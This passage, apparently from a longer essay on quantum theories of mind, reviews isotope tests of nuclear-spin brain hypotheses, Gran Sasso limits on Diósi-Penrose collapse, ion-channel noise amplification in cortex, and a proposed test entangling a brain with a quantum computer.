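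Isotopes offer a way to test the proposal. Isotopes of an element are almost identical chemically but can differ in nuclear spin, so if spin matters to the brain, exchanging one isotope for another should have an effect. Fisher and his colleagues propose comparing lithium-6 and lithium-7 in animals, because lithium is used to treat bipolar disorder, and comparing isotopes of xenon, an anaesthetic. They also suggest looking directly for long-lived phosphorus coherence in brain tissue.

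Ma and Wang describe mixed results. Lithium isotopes have had different effects on animal behaviour, and xenon isotopes with nuclear spin were weaker anaesthetics in mice than those without it. But calcium-43, which has nuclear spin, and calcium-40, which has none, reversed a deepening of anaesthesia in mice equally well. Later calculations suggest that the phosphorus spins in a Posner molecule would lose their entanglement much sooner than Fisher hoped, and nobody has observed such entanglement.

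The positive results do not require Posner molecules. In some chemical reactions, two molecules each have an unpaired electron, and the spins of nearby nuclei can alter what the reaction produces. In September 2026, Sacchi calculated in *Lithium isotope effects and magnetic interactions in flavin–ascorbyl radical pairs* that the two lithium isotopes could have different effects on such a reaction involving vitamin C, but did not test this in a brain. If the reaction occurs in the brain, nuclear spin, a quantum property, would influence brain chemistry, but the influence could reach nerve cells through ordinary changes in the amounts of chemicals.

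Christian Kerskens and a colleague looked for entanglement in the whole brain using an unusual form of magnetic resonance imaging, and found signals in time with the heartbeat. They interpreted these as evidence of entangled spins, and reported that the signals diminished when people lost consciousness. A critic replied that the movement of blood and tissue, together with ordinary magnetic interactions, could produce similar signals. According to Ma and Wang, no independent team has published a replication.

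### Radiation from gravity-related collapse

Penrose's theory also claims that gravity causes superpositions to collapse outside the brain. Donadi, Piscicchia and colleagues (2021) tested this claim in *Underground test of gravity-related wave function collapse*. If collapses happen at random, they should jostle charged particles and make them give off faint radiation. To look for this radiation, the researchers placed a germanium detector in the Gran Sasso laboratory in Italy, where the rock above blocks nearly all cosmic rays, and collected data for about 62 days. They recorded 576 events in the energy range they analysed, compared with 506 expected from known sources. This excess was not compelling evidence of collapse.

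The predicted number of extra events depends on R₀, the distance over which the theory spreads out the mass of each nucleus:

extra events ≈ (1.8 × 10⁻²⁹)/R₀³, with R₀ in metres.

Penrose suggested setting R₀ to the typical distance of a nucleus in the crystal from its average position, about 5 × 10⁻¹² metres. With this value, the formula predicts more than 140,000 extra events. R₀ must be at least about eleven times larger for the formula to be consistent with the data.

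*Did the Gran Sasso Experiment Rule Out the Diósi-Penrose Theory?* (Curceanu, Bortolotti and colleagues, 2026) explains that the prediction combines Penrose's value for R₀ with Diósi's equations for random collapse. The experiment ruled out that combination, which is less than people often suppose. It did not test Penrose's formula for the collapse time, because the formula alone predicts no radiation. It also left open Diósi's equations with a larger R₀, and some versions in which the random disturbance is weaker at high frequencies. The paper also reports a newer limit from XENONnT, a dark matter detector, which requires R₀ to be at least 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ metres if Diósi's standard equations hold.

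That limit is a problem for the microtubule theory if its collapses follow those equations. The estimate of 20 billion tubulins assumes that the mass of each nucleus is confined to the nucleus itself. If the mass is spread over a distance about 100,000 times the width of the nucleus, moving it by one nuclear width makes almost no gravitational difference. By a rough calculation, a collapse after 25 milliseconds would then need more than 10²⁴ tubulins, whereas Ma and Wang put the number in a brain at about 10¹⁹. Larger movements of the protein would reduce the number needed, but they would also shorten the decoherence time that Hagan and colleagues calculated.

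Penrose can reply that he never accepted Diósi's random collapses. The experiments don't rule out the kind of process he proposes, but only because nobody has yet written equations for it that give a testable prediction.

### From one ion channel to behaviour

The brain could amplify chance without any long-lived coherence. Electrical signals in nerve cells depend on ion channels, tiny pores that flicker open and shut as heat jostles them. If a patch of membrane has n channels, each open with probability p and independent of the others, the number open at a given moment is typically

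np ± √(np(1 − p)).

If each of 100 ion channels has a probability of 0.1 of being open, the number open at any moment is 10 ± 3, a variation of 30 per cent. With 10,000 channels, it is 1,000 ± 30, or 3 per cent. Thin nerve fibres and small synapses have fewer channels than large cells, so they are noisier. Synapses add further noise because they often fail to release transmitter.

Single nerve cells can still be very reliable. Zachary Mainen and Terrence Sejnowski (1995), in *Reliability of Spike Timing in Neocortical Neurons*, repeatedly injected the same current into cells in slices of rat cortex. When the current was constant, the timing of the impulses in different trials drifted apart. When it fluctuated as natural input does, the cells repeated the timing of their impulses to within about a millisecond. So the mechanism that generates impulses adds little noise when the input varies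 strongly. Much of the variability in a living brain presumably comes from synapses and from the activity of other cells.

Small differences can spread through a living network. *Sensitivity to Perturbations In Vivo Implies High Noise and Suggests Rate Coding in Cortex* (Michael London and colleagues, 2010) estimated that adding a single impulse to one cell in a rat's cortex produced about 28 extra impulses among the cells it connected to. If each of those had the same effect, there would be 784 extra impulses at the next step and about 22,000 at the one after. Activity does not keep growing like this, or any stray impulse would cause a seizure, but the pattern of which cells fire could soon be quite different.

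A different pattern of firing need not lead to different behaviour. London and colleagues concluded that the cortex probably relies mainly on how often cells fire, not on exactly when each impulse occurs. Averaging over many impulses would remove most of the noise. Even many stray impulses probably wouldn't change Tom's dislike of heat, but a single one might decide his choice between two mountain villages he likes equally. The experiments show amplification within a network, but nobody has traced the opening of an ion channel through to a person's decision.

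### Noise and fundamental chance

This noise does not show that the brain is indeterministic. An ion channel would also appear to open at random if molecules followed the deterministic laws of classical physics, just as the motion of the bead on the wire looks like a series of coin tosses.

However, quantum mechanics still applies to these molecules. Tegmark gives the quantum wavelength of a water molecule at body temperature as about 0.03 nanometres, roughly a tenth of the molecule's width. Quantum uncertainty therefore makes the point where two molecules collide slightly uncertain, and each collision magnifies the uncertainty about where they go next. After a few collisions, the theory no longer gives even an approximate single path for each molecule. If quantum events involve fundamental chance, the thermal noise in nerve cells almost certainly does too, even though decoherence is extremely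 fast. If the de Broglie-Bohm theory is true, the same noise is deterministic.

A brain may amplify noise that a chip's logic gates would remove, but that does not show whether amplification matters to consciousness. Ion channels open and close at random in the heart, and in the brain under general anaesthetic, so microscopic chance is not enough for experience. Amplified chance is probably not enough either, since a Geiger counter turns the decay of one atom into an audible click and few people think it feels anything. It is harder to test whether amplified chance is necessary, because experimenters cannot remove the noise from a living brain and ask the person what has changed.

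### An attempt to test experience directly

Hartmut Neven, who leads Google's work on quantum computers, and his colleagues have proposed experiments meant to address consciousness itself. In *Testing the Conjecture That Quantum Processes Create Conscious Experience* (2024), they suggest that an experience occurs whenever a superposition forms, whereas Penrose thinks it occurs when one collapses. They also suggest that the superposition's structure determines what the experience is like, and that entanglement explains why a person's experiences form a single whole.

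Their programme begins with laboratory work on whether quantum effects play a part in anaesthesia, including further tests of the xenon isotopes. The most ambitious step would entangle a person's brain with a quantum computer. If the conjecture is right, adding qubits to the shared state should make her experience richer, which she could report. Nobody knows which part of the brain to connect, or how to keep the connection coherent for long enough.

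The experiment would also need a control, because a device attached to someone's brain might change her experience simply by sending signals to her nerve cells, as existing brain implants do. The researchers would have to compare two connections that delivered signals with the same statistics, only one of which involved entanglement, without telling her which was which. This comparison would be especially difficult because entanglement alone cannot be used to send a message. If her side of the connection received nothing but entanglement, the statistics of her reports would be the same in both conditions, whatever she experienced.
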